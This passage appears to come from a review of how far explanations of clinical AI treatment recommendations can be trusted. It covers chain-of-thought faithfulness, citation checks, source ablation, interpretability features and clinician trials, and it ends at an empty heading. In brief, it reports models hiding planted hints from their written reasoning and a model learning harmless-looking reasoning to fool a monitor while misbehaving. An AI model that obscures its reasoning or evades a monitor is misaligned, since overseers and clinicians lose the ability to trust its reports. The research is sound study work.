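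Careful reading can catch silent corrections, a kind of unfaithful reasoning in which a model makes an error and later fixes it without saying so. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step. The 13 must have come from something other than the written calculation. A medical answer would show the same problem if it gave a kidney function of 60 in one line and a drug dose suited to a kidney function of 30 in the next. The physicians in Afolabi's study flagged silent corrections in only 0.7% to 3.3% of their ratings, depending on the model.

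### The dispute over what counts as unfaithful

Barez and colleagues argue that a model's written reasoning is not enough to explain its answer unless someone verifies it by other means. In their view, the steps of a faithful explanation must affect the answer, and the explanation must leave out no important cause. They also want its logic to be sound, but apply this criterion loosely because a faithful account of bad reasoning would contain bad reasoning. They cite a 2025 experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

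One analysis of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought concluded that 21.7% relied on it as a true account of how a model works. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 (40%) did.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replied to an earlier version of this argument. They accept that some reasoning is unfaithful but object to treating every unmentioned hint as proof of unfaithfulness. A model's calculations run through billions of numbers at once, and a short text has to leave most of that out, so an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false.

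The researchers tested this on general-knowledge and science questions, not medical ones. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. In three small models, at least 80% of the explanations counted as unfaithful under the usual test, because the hint had changed the answer and the text didn't mention it. The researchers then replaced the reasoning in these cases with three dots. More than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one. The text had therefore contributed to those answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

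Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many explanations for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. They think the rise shows that the models could often report the hint but left it out of any one short text. The figure is less reassuring for a clinician, who normally reads one explanation. If only 13% of explanations mention a hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is already 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. Extra samples hardly raised the chance of a mention for these models when the hint came from hidden data or a visual pattern instead of a professor's opinion. The language model used to detect mentions was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones.

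Their most informative test separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer:

direct effect = *p*(hint, old reasoning) − *p*(no hint, old reasoning)

indirect effect = *p*(no hint, new reasoning) − *p*(no hint, old reasoning)

Here *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, the old reasoning is what the model wrote without the hint, and the new reasoning is what it wrote with it. Suppose a tool recommends both drugs for the watchmaker with probability 0.30. Adding a note that a senior colleague favours both drugs, while keeping the old reasoning, raises this to 0.50, so the direct effect is 0.20. Removing the note but inserting the reasoning the tool wrote after seeing it gives 0.55, so the indirect effect is 0.25. This indirect effect means that the note changed the answer by changing the reasoning, even if the written reasoning mentions only lymph nodes and relapse.

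Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects of this kind in all three small models with the professor hint. Their results are good evidence that written reasoning often contributes to the answer. But in the watchmaker's case, the doctor would still not learn from the written reasoning that the colleague's note had changed the recommendation, whether one calls that reasoning unfaithful or incomplete.

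The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, that a faithful explanation need not describe every calculation, and that models may depend on their written steps when a task is hard. Both papers recommend checking the reasoning with other methods. For a disputed treatment, this means running a counterfactual test on each stated reason.

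Barez and colleagues argue that this standard is fair even though doctors also rationalise, because human experts' accounts can be checked against documents and other evidence, and people aren't normally trained to keep their stated reasons apart from their real ones. Training can accidentally push a model to do this. In one experiment they cite, developers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitoring system, and it learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing to misbehave.

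### Whether a cited source exists and supports the claim

A real reference may not support the sentence it follows, and even one that does may not have influenced the tool's answer, so whether a reference exists, supports the sentence, and influenced the answer must each be checked separately.

Invented references are now a minor problem in tools that search the literature. Lotan and colleagues could not confirm any among OpenEvidence's references, but they found attribution errors in three abstracts. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 studies, also reports that the tool avoided invented citations. OpenEvidence performed best on questions that guidelines cover, and its accuracy varied in complex cases.

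Support is harder to measure, because someone has to compare each statement with its source. SourceCheckup, which Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues described in *Nature Communications* in 2025, automates the comparison. It splits an answer into separate statements, fetches the cited pages and has a language model judge whether they support each statement. The researchers applied it to seven models' answers to 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported.

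Those models are old, so their rates should not be applied to current tools. An unsupported statement can still be true if the model learned it in training and attached the wrong reference. But a clinician who opens that reference to check a dose will not find it there.

In a newer study of this problem, Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked OpenEvidence specific questions about drug treatment. According to UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026), the tool made dosing errors for a heart medicine, including recommending a dangerously high dose. When asked about managing a miscarriage, it summarised research that did not apply. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a note from a health librarians' association, says that earlier research had largely overlooked errors in how the tool summarises its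 sources.

The study shows that such errors occur but not how often, because the researchers chose questions to probe the tool's limits. Finding the problem in the miscarriage answer required noticing that the cited research concerned a different situation from the one in the question. Checking that the reference existed and that the tool had summarised it correctly would not have exposed this. A clinician outside the specialty may well miss such a mismatch, and OpenEvidence receives many questions from such clinicians.

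### Whether the source drove the answer

A developer or researcher can test whether a source drove a recommendation by removing it from the documents given to the model and asking again. The table shows an invented example. A tool has retrieved three documents for the watchmaker's case: a current guideline that favours two drugs, a review article that repeats the guideline's advice, and a trial in which oxaliplatin often worsened existing nerve damage. The tool's answer cites only the guideline.

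| Documents given to the model | Rate of recommending both drugs |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.80 |
| All except the guideline | 0.78 |
| All except the review | 0.79 |
| Only the trial | 0.35 |
| All except the trial | 0.95 |
| None | 0.75 |

Removing the guideline barely changes the rate, but removing both the guideline and the review lowers it to 0.35. The two contain the same advice, and either is enough to keep the recommendation in place, so the small effect of removing the guideline alone doesn't mean the citation was just for show. The trial has the largest effect of any single document, although the answer never cites it. A reader who followed the citation would find the guideline but would not learn that the tool had also retrieved evidence against the guideline's advice.

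The last row shows that the model recommends both drugs 75% of the time without any documents, so its trained-in knowledge already favours them. The guideline and the review mainly offset the trial. A clinic that wanted to know why the tool differs from its tumour board would learn more from this table than from the reference list.

Documents can change a tool's answers. When Ahmed and colleagues added one outdated document, GPT-5.5 stopped giving most of its correct medical answers. Their experiment did not test whether the sources a tool cites are the ones that influenced its answer. A developer can build a tool that writes its answer first and then looks for matching references. Those references support the text but played no part in producing it.

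A tester who removes a source also has to stop the software from searching again, or it may replace the source with another copy of the same advice. As with patient facts, each version needs many runs and the number of possible versions grows quickly, so a tester would normally remove documents one at a time, then in groups that give the same advice. Someone who only has access to a finished product usually can't control which documents reach the model. Telling the model to ignore a certain guideline is a poor substitute, because it still receives the text and the instruction may affect the answer.

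### What automatic evidence grades add

Even a real, relevant source that influenced the answer may be weak evidence. In July 2026 OpenEvidence launched EvidenceGrade, a feature that rates the certainty of the literature behind an answer. According to *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026), the feature adapts GRADE, the method that the World Health Organization and many guideline committees use.

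GRADE sorts evidence into four levels of certainty, from high to very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies usually start at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as biased methods, conflicting results, few patients, or study participants who differ from the people in question. They can also raise it, for example when an effect is very large.

A visible evidence grade could help explain some differences between the tool's recommendations and specialist practice. If a tool recommends a new drug based on one small study without a comparison group, a low grade would show why a specialist might prefer to wait. This is most useful for questions that no guideline covers, and Pennic reports that the company wants to extend grading to them. Pennic's article relays the company's description of the feature and does not report a test of its accuracy. GRADE also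 depends on judgement, and human reviewers can disagree about whether a flaw is serious enough to lower a rating.

A high evidence grade would not have prevented every error that the Wisconsin researchers found. A tool can misquote the dose from an excellent trial, or apply the trial to the wrong patient unless the grading considers the person in the question as well as the study. In the watchmaker's case, the evidence that adding oxaliplatin lowers the risk of relapse could deserve a high grade, but that grade would not reflect how much he values the feeling in his fingers.

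A grade also doesn't show whether the tool failed to retrieve relevant evidence. Open Pharma's *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual*, a commentary from a project on medical publishing, asks how users can be confident that summaries represent all the evidence when the tool lacks access to every biomedical journal. If a decisive new trial appears in a journal the tool can't access, the tool could correctly grade the older evidence as strong and still recommend the older treatment.

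## Can the inner workings of the model show what drove a recommendation?

Researchers can sometimes trace which concepts inside a language model led to its answer. They have done this for a diagnostic question, chest X-ray readings and document searches, but none of the studies cited here traced a choice between treatments.

Examining the model's inner workings could show why a symptom didn't affect a recommendation, which tests from the outside can't. Suppose a clinic deletes the watchmaker's numb feet from the case and the tool still recommends both drugs. The tool may never have connected numb feet with nerve damage, or it may have made the connection but given more weight to the risk of relapse. A doctor could fix the first problem by typing "nerve damage". Rewording the case wouldn't remove the second, because it is a difference in priorities.

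### Splitting the model's activity into features

A language model turns each word of a case into a long list of numbers and recalculates the list in a series of steps called layers. These lists are the model's internal activity. They are hard to interpret because a single number usually helps represent many unrelated concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a second model that rewrites each list as a sum of a few recurring patterns, called features. Researchers first run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activity. They then train the autoencoder to rebuild each recorded list from as few features as possible, by minimising

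|*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ × (penalty for active features)

Here *h* is the original list, *ĥ* is the rebuilt one, and λ sets how strongly training favours using few features. Finally, the researchers label each feature by reading the texts in which it is most active. If those texts all describe numb hands and feet, the researchers might label the feature "nerve damage".

In an invented example, the model's activity is three numbers, (3.1, 1, 2). The autoencoder rebuilds it as 2 × (1, 0, 1), the pattern for nerve damage, plus 1 × (1, 1, 0), the pattern for old age. That gives (3, 1, 2), leaving 0.1 unexplained in the first position. To test whether nerve damage matters, a researcher subtracts its contribution, which leaves (1.1, 1, 0), and lets the model finish its answer. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies,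 explains why the edit should keep the unexplained part. If it disappeared too, nobody could tell whether the answer changed because of the feature or the autoencoder's error.

Activation patching copies activity from one run of the model into another. A researcher runs the model on the original case and saves its activity, then runs it on a changed version. The researcher repeats the second run with the saved activity inserted at one place and measures how far the output moves back:

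share recovered = (patched − changed) / (original − changed)

Suppose a tool recommends both drugs at a rate of 0.80 when the watchmaker has no nerve damage and 0.50 when the watchmaker does. If inserting activity from the first run into the second raises the second rate to 0.65, the patch recovers half of the difference.

Researchers can also swap one concept for another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, it answered Sacramento.

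### From symptoms to a question about eyesight

In the same study, Lindsey and colleagues described a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant. She had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked the model to choose one other symptom to ask about. Its two most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication that they had not mentioned in the prompt.

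Features for preeclampsia were nevertheless active. The researchers traced the links between features using a variant of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the model's calculations as well as its activity. Pregnancy contributed most to activating the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure and then the other findings. The preeclampsia features in turn strengthened features for further signs of the disease, including the two most likely answers. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease were also active.

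The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia features. The features for other signs of preeclampsia weakened, and the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. This is good evidence that preeclampsia influenced the original answer. Deleting the pregnancy from the case could have shown that the pregnancy mattered, but not that it affected the answer through preeclampsia. The model's written rationale also named preeclampsia, so it agreed with the internal evidence here.

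These findings come from one prompt with textbook symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues call the work "only a single, brief case study" and warn against trusting a model's medical answers without expert involvement. The result was less clear for a second prompt, about a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles. Features for a blocked heart artery contributed to the model's suggestion to ask about chest pain, but the man's symptoms had done little to activate those features. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model was comparing a blocked artery with heart failure as possible diagnoses.

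Tan, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models*, found that language models diagnose by matching familiar patterns while also reasoning through several steps. A trace may therefore show a sensible chain of steps but leave out a shortcut that also contributed to the answer.

### A concept can be present without driving the answer

In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) looked for broader medical concepts in 11 models. They used up to 8,617 hospital discharge summaries, sorted into 17 disease categories, such as circulatory or respiratory, using codes that professional coders had assigned.

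Every model had features that were more active for one category than for the rest. In pairs of summaries, one from the category and one from outside it, the best single feature was more active on the one from the category roughly 70% to 92% of the time, depending on the model.

The researchers then strengthened the matching concept while each model sorted summaries into categories. The probability of the correct category rose by 4 to 8 percentage points in the five Qwen models and by 0.1 to 1.9 points in the six Gemma models. The rise could be due to chance in two of the Gemma models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that all 11 models use the concepts, but the evidence for the Gemma models is weak, since a random change of the same size worked about as well in two of the six.

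The results also show that finding a concept inside a model isn't enough to establish that it drove a recommendation. In one Qwen model, the concepts were about equally easy to read at many layers, but changing them had more than ten times as much effect at some layers as at others.

The researchers also checked whether answers with stronger concepts were better. A surgeon in training and a medical student compared pairs of answers about muscle and bone problems. They preferred the answer with the stronger relevant concept in 56% of comparisons, which could easily be chance. In the quarter of comparisons with the largest difference in strength, they preferred it 76% of the time. Because the test had only two raters and covered one specialty, the result is more a lead for further work than a way to choose between answers.

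### Why rewording a question changed the answer

In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) asked models the same yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays in several wordings. They collected 158 cases in which rewording the question reversed the answer of MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, and compared the model's features before and after the rewording.

One feature responded to formal language. Its activity was 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?", although the two questions mean the same thing. When the feature was active, the model was more likely to answer "no".

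Undoing the change in this one feature reversed an average of 45% of the shift between "yes" and "no". It fully restored the original answer in 23 of the 158 cases, so other causes must account for much of the problem. The researchers had also chosen the feature using these same cases, so the result may overstate its effect. Switching the feature off for all questions was a fairer test. The share of questions with a reversed answer fell from 15.6% to 10.8% on X-rays from Boston and from 42.4% to 33.8% on X-rays from Spain, while accuracy fell by 1.3 and 1.5 percentage points respectively.

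Vaidyanathan and colleagues also cite work on variable reasoning in cancer cases. In that work, changing only the prompt's format shifted models' accuracy at staging tumours by more than 50%, and the strongest features inside a larger MedGemma model represented wording.

Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026) studied how MedGemma-27B invents medical reasons to support a user's wrong hint. They found that this tendency is spread widely through the model and takes many forms, so switching off a single feature is unlikely to fix it.

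### Why a search returned one document rather than another

The search step of a clinical synthesis tool is easier to explain than the model's answer, because a passage's score is a simple sum. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the lists of numbers that represent questions and passages in medical search. After scaling, each feature adds to the passage's score its strength in the question multiplied by its strength in the passage.

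One question was how kidney stones affect quality of life. The top-ranked passage answered it. The sixth-ranked passage came from a study of another disease in which some patients had kidney stones. The table lists the four features that best separate the two passages and how much each feature added to each passage's score.

| Feature | Top-ranked passage | Sixth-ranked passage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of life | 0.30 | 0.18 |
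| Kidney stones | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Kidney disease | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Pandemic impact | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Sum | 0.59 | 0.42 |

These four features make up about three-quarters of each passage's total score.

A second question was which laboratory tests newborns taking retinoids (drugs related to vitamin A) need, and how often. The passage with the answer ranked 23rd, while a passage about acne patients that never mentioned children ranked fourth. The acne passage scored well on the features for laboratory work, retinoids and surveillance but zero on the one for infant health, so it matched the topic but not the type of patient. A search for the watchmaker could likewise return a trial of oxaliplatin in people with healthy nerves, and a similar list of features would show the developer why.

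The researchers used the features to rank the passages, so the explanation describes their modified search and may not describe the original one. It also covers only the search, so it can't show what a language model did with the passages it received.

### The missing studies of treatment choice

*Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* is the closest work to treatment. It mapped where five models store knowledge about patients' ages, symptoms, diseases and drugs. Llama 3.3-70B processes most of this knowledge in the first half of its layers. Knowing where a model stores facts about oxaliplatin doesn't explain why it recommends the drug to a man with numb feet.

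A study of treatment choice could start with cases in which one fact about the patient changes what specialists do. Researchers would suppress the features that represent that fact, check whether the recommendation changed, and compare the effect with that of deleting the fact from the text. For a new drug that the model never recommends, they could look for features that represent the drug and strengthen them. If the model then recommended the drug only for suitable patients, it probably had information about the drug but gave it too little weight. If they found no such features, the model might lack that information, or the autoencoder might have failed to capture it.

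Treatment recommendations would be harder to study than the preeclampsia question, where the researchers only had to explain the model's next word or two. A recommendation can be several paragraphs long, name three drugs, and depend on a dozen patient facts as well as the retrieved documents.

### What an internal explanation can miss

Most clinics could not run such a study, because it requires reading and changing the model's internal activity. The developer and anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, can do that, but a clinic that types questions into a commercial product can't. Search models are a partial exception. Bouchacourt and Brison could analyse one of Google's because Google gives users the model's final list of numbers for each text, although its earlier layers remain hidden.

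Even with full access to a model, much of its activity remains unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features and got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They traced the links in an imitation of the model, which they corrected with error terms that nobody can interpret. Their method also doesn't explain how the model selects which earlier words to use at each step. The trace could therefore miss a patient fact that drove the recommendation through the error terms or that selection.

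An inactive feature doesn't prove that a concept is absent. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an autoencoder may split one concept across several features, or a narrower feature may take over part of it. The feature for nerve damage might be inactive in the watchmaker's case because a narrower feature for nerve damage in diabetes is active instead.

Editing a model's internal concepts can overstate or understate their role in a recommendation. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which patching changed the answer through a route the model had not been using. If strengthening "nerve damage" makes a tool drop oxaliplatin, the tool can respond to that concept, but it may not have done so in its original answer. Suppressing a concept the model did use may also change nothing, because the model has a second route to the same answer, just as deleting one of two related facts from a case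 can leave the recommendation unchanged.

The labels are guesses, too. The "pandemic impact" feature in the kidney stone search was active for a question unrelated to pandemics, so it may respond to any talk of impact. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a label weak evidence if it rests only on the texts with the highest activity. A better test is whether someone can use the label to predict the feature's activity on new texts, including ones chosen to be misleading. Bouchacourt and Brison had five medical experts try this on 30 passages, and the experts' averaged predictions were right for 27. But the researchers had drawn the features from the 60 with the clearest labels. When a language model made such predictions for a wider range of features, the correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.44 on the kind of text used to write the labels and 0.23 to 0.33 on other medical collections.

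### How complete an explanation to expect

Explaining a model completely is no longer the main goal of two leading research groups. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is the growing need to find out why models misbehave, including cases where they have attacked real computer systems. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

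Lindsey is also concerned that a model's outputs and written reasoning will reveal fewer problems as models improve, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An audit of a model's written reasons can find less when the model does more of its reasoning this way.

Some researchers are more hopeful about full explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that most of a model's own units are readable as they stand, even in models with trillions of internal numbers. If this is right, researchers may not need an autoencoder to untangle the units, and internal explanations would no longer depend on an imperfect copy of the model. Researchers would still have to test whether each unit's label is correct and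 whether the unit affected the recommendation.

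## Do explanations help clinicians judge a recommendation they disagree with?

Clinicians often want AI tools to give reasons, but there is little evidence that reasons improve treatment decisions. In the October 2026 sepsis study by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians did best when the system named one treatment and gave almost no explanation. They often adjusted its advice instead of following it. When the advice was poor, adjusting it usually worked better than choosing a very different treatment.

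### How the sepsis system chose a treatment

The system recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among the 100 past patients most similar to the current one. It chooses from twelve treatments for the next four hours, which combine four options for fluid (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or a diuretic to remove fluid) with three for vasopressors (none, one or several). Because the 100 patients are spread over twelve treatments, some of the death rates may be based on only a few people.

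To compare the system's choices with doctors' choices, the researchers gave +15 points for a patient who left hospital alive and −15 for one who died, with small adjustments along the way for changes in organ function. The table shows the estimated difference in points for the 6,928 test patients, where a positive number means the system's choices scored higher.

| Patients | System minus doctors | 95% confidence interval |
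|---|---|---|
| All | +2.97 | 1.22 to 4.61 |
| Severe organ failure | +2.37 | −1.28 to 5.37 |
| Widely differing treatment options | −1.43 | −4.21 to 1.83 |
| Many plausible treatment options | −1.70 | −4.97 to 3.72 |
| Abnormal signs in several organ systems | −2.98 | −6.24 to 1.38 |

The intervals for the four smaller groups all include zero, so the system may not have been worse than the doctors in any of them. But its results were significantly worse for patients with widely differing options than for other patients, and also for those with abnormal signs in several organ systems. Severe illness alone made little difference.

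The system also disagreed with doctors more often in complex cases, where its advice seemed least reliable. It matched their vasopressor decisions 90.5% of the time overall but only 74.6% for patients with many plausible options.

### What 228 physicians did with the advice

In late 2025, researchers had 228 American critical care physicians each choose among 14 to 16 possible plans for each of four to six difficult written cases. They randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. They withheld the advice on one random case per physician to see how physicians decided without it. Five sepsis specialists had already rated every plan without seeing the system's advice, and a physician's choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case.

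| Advice | Physicians' optimal decisions | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it. They also did better than unaided physicians, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.077). A supplementary analysis that also counted "good enough" decisions and adjusted for the quality of the advice found a significant gain, but it was one of several analyses. Physicians made better decisions with a single recommendation than with a list of options to avoid (*p* = 0.002), which was the clearest result.

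Some physicians who saw several options found them confusing. One wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." The researchers had expected the less prescriptive formats to protect physicians from bad advice by giving them more room to think.

The screen with the single recommendation explained only that the system had compared deaths among 100 similar patients. It did not show which facts about the patient had mattered. No group received a fuller explanation, so the experiment can't show whether one would have helped, though specialists could often cope with poor advice without it.

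### How physicians adapted poor advice

Sivaraman and colleagues arranged the treatments in a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other. They called a plan "adjacent" if it matched the recommendation on one and was a single step away on the other. For example, if the system recommended up to a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, up to a litre with one vasopressor would be adjacent.

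| Choice | Without advice | With a recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended plan, all cases | 8.0% | 26.8% |
| An adjacent plan, when the advice was good | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| An adjacent plan, when the advice was poor | 25.5% | 38.8% |

The shift towards the exact recommendation did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, which suggests some over-reliance (following AI advice when it is wrong). But physicians chose adjacent plans less often when the advice was good and apparently more often when it was poor. This increase could be due to chance, although the difference between the two changes was statistically clear. When the advice was poor, adjacent plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

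In one case, a previously healthy 63-year-old woman had sepsis from a kidney infection and a blood pressure of 71/53. Physicians who saw the recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely than unaided physicians to choose to start a vasopressor only if fluid didn't work. The system could not have recommended this, because none of its twelve treatments depended on how the patient responded.

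The researchers think the disagreement made physicians reconsider the case and move partway towards the advice. Some comments support this. Seven physicians, five of them in the single-recommendation group, wrote that the advice had made them think harder or re-evaluate the patient. One felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

Physicians could produce much the same pattern by always moving one step towards the advice, whatever its quality. Those who start next to a good recommendation would end up on it, while those who start two steps from a poor one would end up beside it. If the best plan happens to lie beside the poor recommendation, the compromise would look like good judgement. With only six cases, the experiment can't rule this out. It also had no group that reconsidered the cases without AI, so some of the apparent benefit may have come from taking a second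 look.

Many physicians still wanted reasons. Of the 158 who left comments, 23 asked for a causal explanation of the advice, 13 wanted references to the literature, and 10 asked which clinical features the system used. But one warned that more detail might slow them down as they tried to work out why the system had made its decisions.

### Earlier experiments on treatment

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. Some cases came with a recommendation and one of several kinds of explanation. The recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' agreement with an expert panel. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a short, easily understood explanation, clinicians chose less accurately than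 they did without a recommendation.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) studied 86 intensive care doctors who chose doses of two drugs. An AI suggestion changed their prescriptions, but adding a simple list of the patient facts that most influenced the suggestion did not increase the effect. Doctors' ratings of the explanation's usefulness did not correlate with how much it influenced their doses, so the ratings were a poor measure of its effect.

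In an earlier study, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), some of the sepsis researchers watched 24 intensive care clinicians make decisions on real cases with an AI system that explained its recommendations. The explanations generally increased confidence in the system, but the clinicians often followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another, which the researchers called negotiation.

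A doctor who accepts the recommended fluid but adds a vasopressor has neither followed nor ignored the advice. If researchers score divergences using only those two categories, they will miss how the advice affected the decision.

Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) extended this idea in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* by treating a recommendation as one of several pieces of information a tool could offer, along with unusual features of the case and what other doctors had done for similar patients. One design let a physician select a plan and see the estimated risk that the patient would need a second-line drug. The researchers observed six intensive care teams and asked 25 physicians to think aloud while using eight kinds of information on complex sepsis cases.

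Different information helped physicians with different parts of their reasoning, such as resolving a contradiction, considering an alternative or settling on a plan. Physicians valued information more when it added to what they already knew and was relevant to what they were trying to decide at that moment. The watchmaker's oncologist already knows that cancer in the lymph nodes favours chemotherapy, so an explanation that repeats this adds little. An estimate of how often existing numbness becomes permanent on oxaliplatin could be much more useful. But the study looked closely at physicians' reasoning and doesn't establish that any of these designs would improve treatment.

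The evidence that AI can help with treatment decisions in general is stronger. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which physicians with access to a chatbot performed better on several patient care tasks than physicians without one, and spent more time on the cases. The trial didn't measure the effect of the chatbot's explanations separately, and the extra time may also have helped.

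### Two studies of diagnosis with conflicting results

Two studies published in 2026 compared several kinds of explanation, but both concerned diagnosis. Clinicians did best without an explanation in one study and with a long explanation in the other.

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes the first study, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August. Researchers at MIT and elsewhere asked lay people whether moles were cancerous and asked primary care clinicians to list possible diagnoses for skin conditions. Participants saw an AI prediction with either only a confidence level or one of three explanations: similar images, a heat map of the image regions that had mattered most, or a language model's account in plain words.

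All the methods made lay people more accurate, mostly by helping them recognise harmless moles. But much of the gain came from deferring to an AI that was usually right. Lay people trusted the language model's correct and incorrect explanations alike, and found vague ones more convincing. When the AI was wrong, they lost more accuracy than they gained when it was right.

Clinicians, by contrast, were not misled by incorrect explanations and were most accurate when they saw the prediction alone. Explanations from the language model helped them least. Orson Xu of Columbia University, the study's lead author, suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion. But the two groups did different tasks, so the difference may not be due to expertise alone.

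People also deferred more when they saw the explanation before making their own diagnosis. The researchers suggest asking users for a hypothesis first, then having the AI point out other possibilities.

In the second study, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 patients from short descriptions and scans. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work without AI advice or to see one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

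| Advice | Accuracy of GPT-4's main diagnosis | Radiologists' gain over no advice |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points |

Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little explanation. The researchers conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors.

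However, asking GPT-4 for a different kind of explanation also changed its diagnoses. One patient was a 59-year-old woman with a painful, long-blind eye and tumours in several organs. When asked to explain step by step, GPT-4 correctly diagnosed a melanoma that had started in the eye and spread, but when asked for a list of five diagnoses, it didn't include melanoma. A radiologist who did better with the step-by-step version may have benefited from the right answer, the explanation or both.

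The step-by-step version was right in one more of the 20 cases than the version with little explanation, so a radiologist who always copied the advice would have gained 5 percentage points from the switch. The observed gain was 7.2 points (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2), so the data can't show whether the explanation added anything beyond the extra correct diagnosis. The gain shrank to 2.5 points when the researchers adjusted for decision time and the length of the advice and answers. That adjustment may remove some of the real effect, since the greater length is part of what makes the explanation detailed.

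To isolate an explanation's effect, researchers would have to keep the diagnosis the same and change only the explanation. The skin study seems closer to this, because participants saw a prediction with different kinds of support. Its negative result for clinicians therefore deserves some weight against the positive result in radiology.

### Whether these results apply to treatment

A diagnosis usually has one right answer, and a clinician can often check the reasons for it. If an explanation mentions a mass behind the right eye, a radiologist can look at the scan. A treatment recommendation depends on facts like these, but also on how likely each outcome is and how much the patient cares about it.

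The watchmaker's oncologist can confirm from the pathology report that cancer has reached his lymph nodes, but can't tell by examining him whether two drugs would prevent a relapse that one would not. Even if the oncologist knew, they would still have to ask how much risk he would accept to protect his hands. An explanation can give correct reasons for using two drugs without answering that question.

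In the sepsis experiment, the specialists rated between one and four plans as optimal for each patient, and at least three as somewhat likely to help. Clinicians can be given a good explanation for any of several reasonable treatments, so it is harder to use an explanation to test whether the tool's choice is better. The finding that clinicians catch false explanations of skin conditions may therefore not hold for treatment. The antidepressant experiment gives direct evidence for this doubt, because easily understood explanations did not protect clinicians from wrong advice.

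The suggestion that clinicians decide before seeing the AI's answer seems more likely to carry over to treatment, since it doesn't depend on how easy the explanation is to check. It also leaves a record of what the clinician would have done alone. But the skin study tested it on diagnosis, and forming an opinion first can make a doctor too reluctant to change it.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

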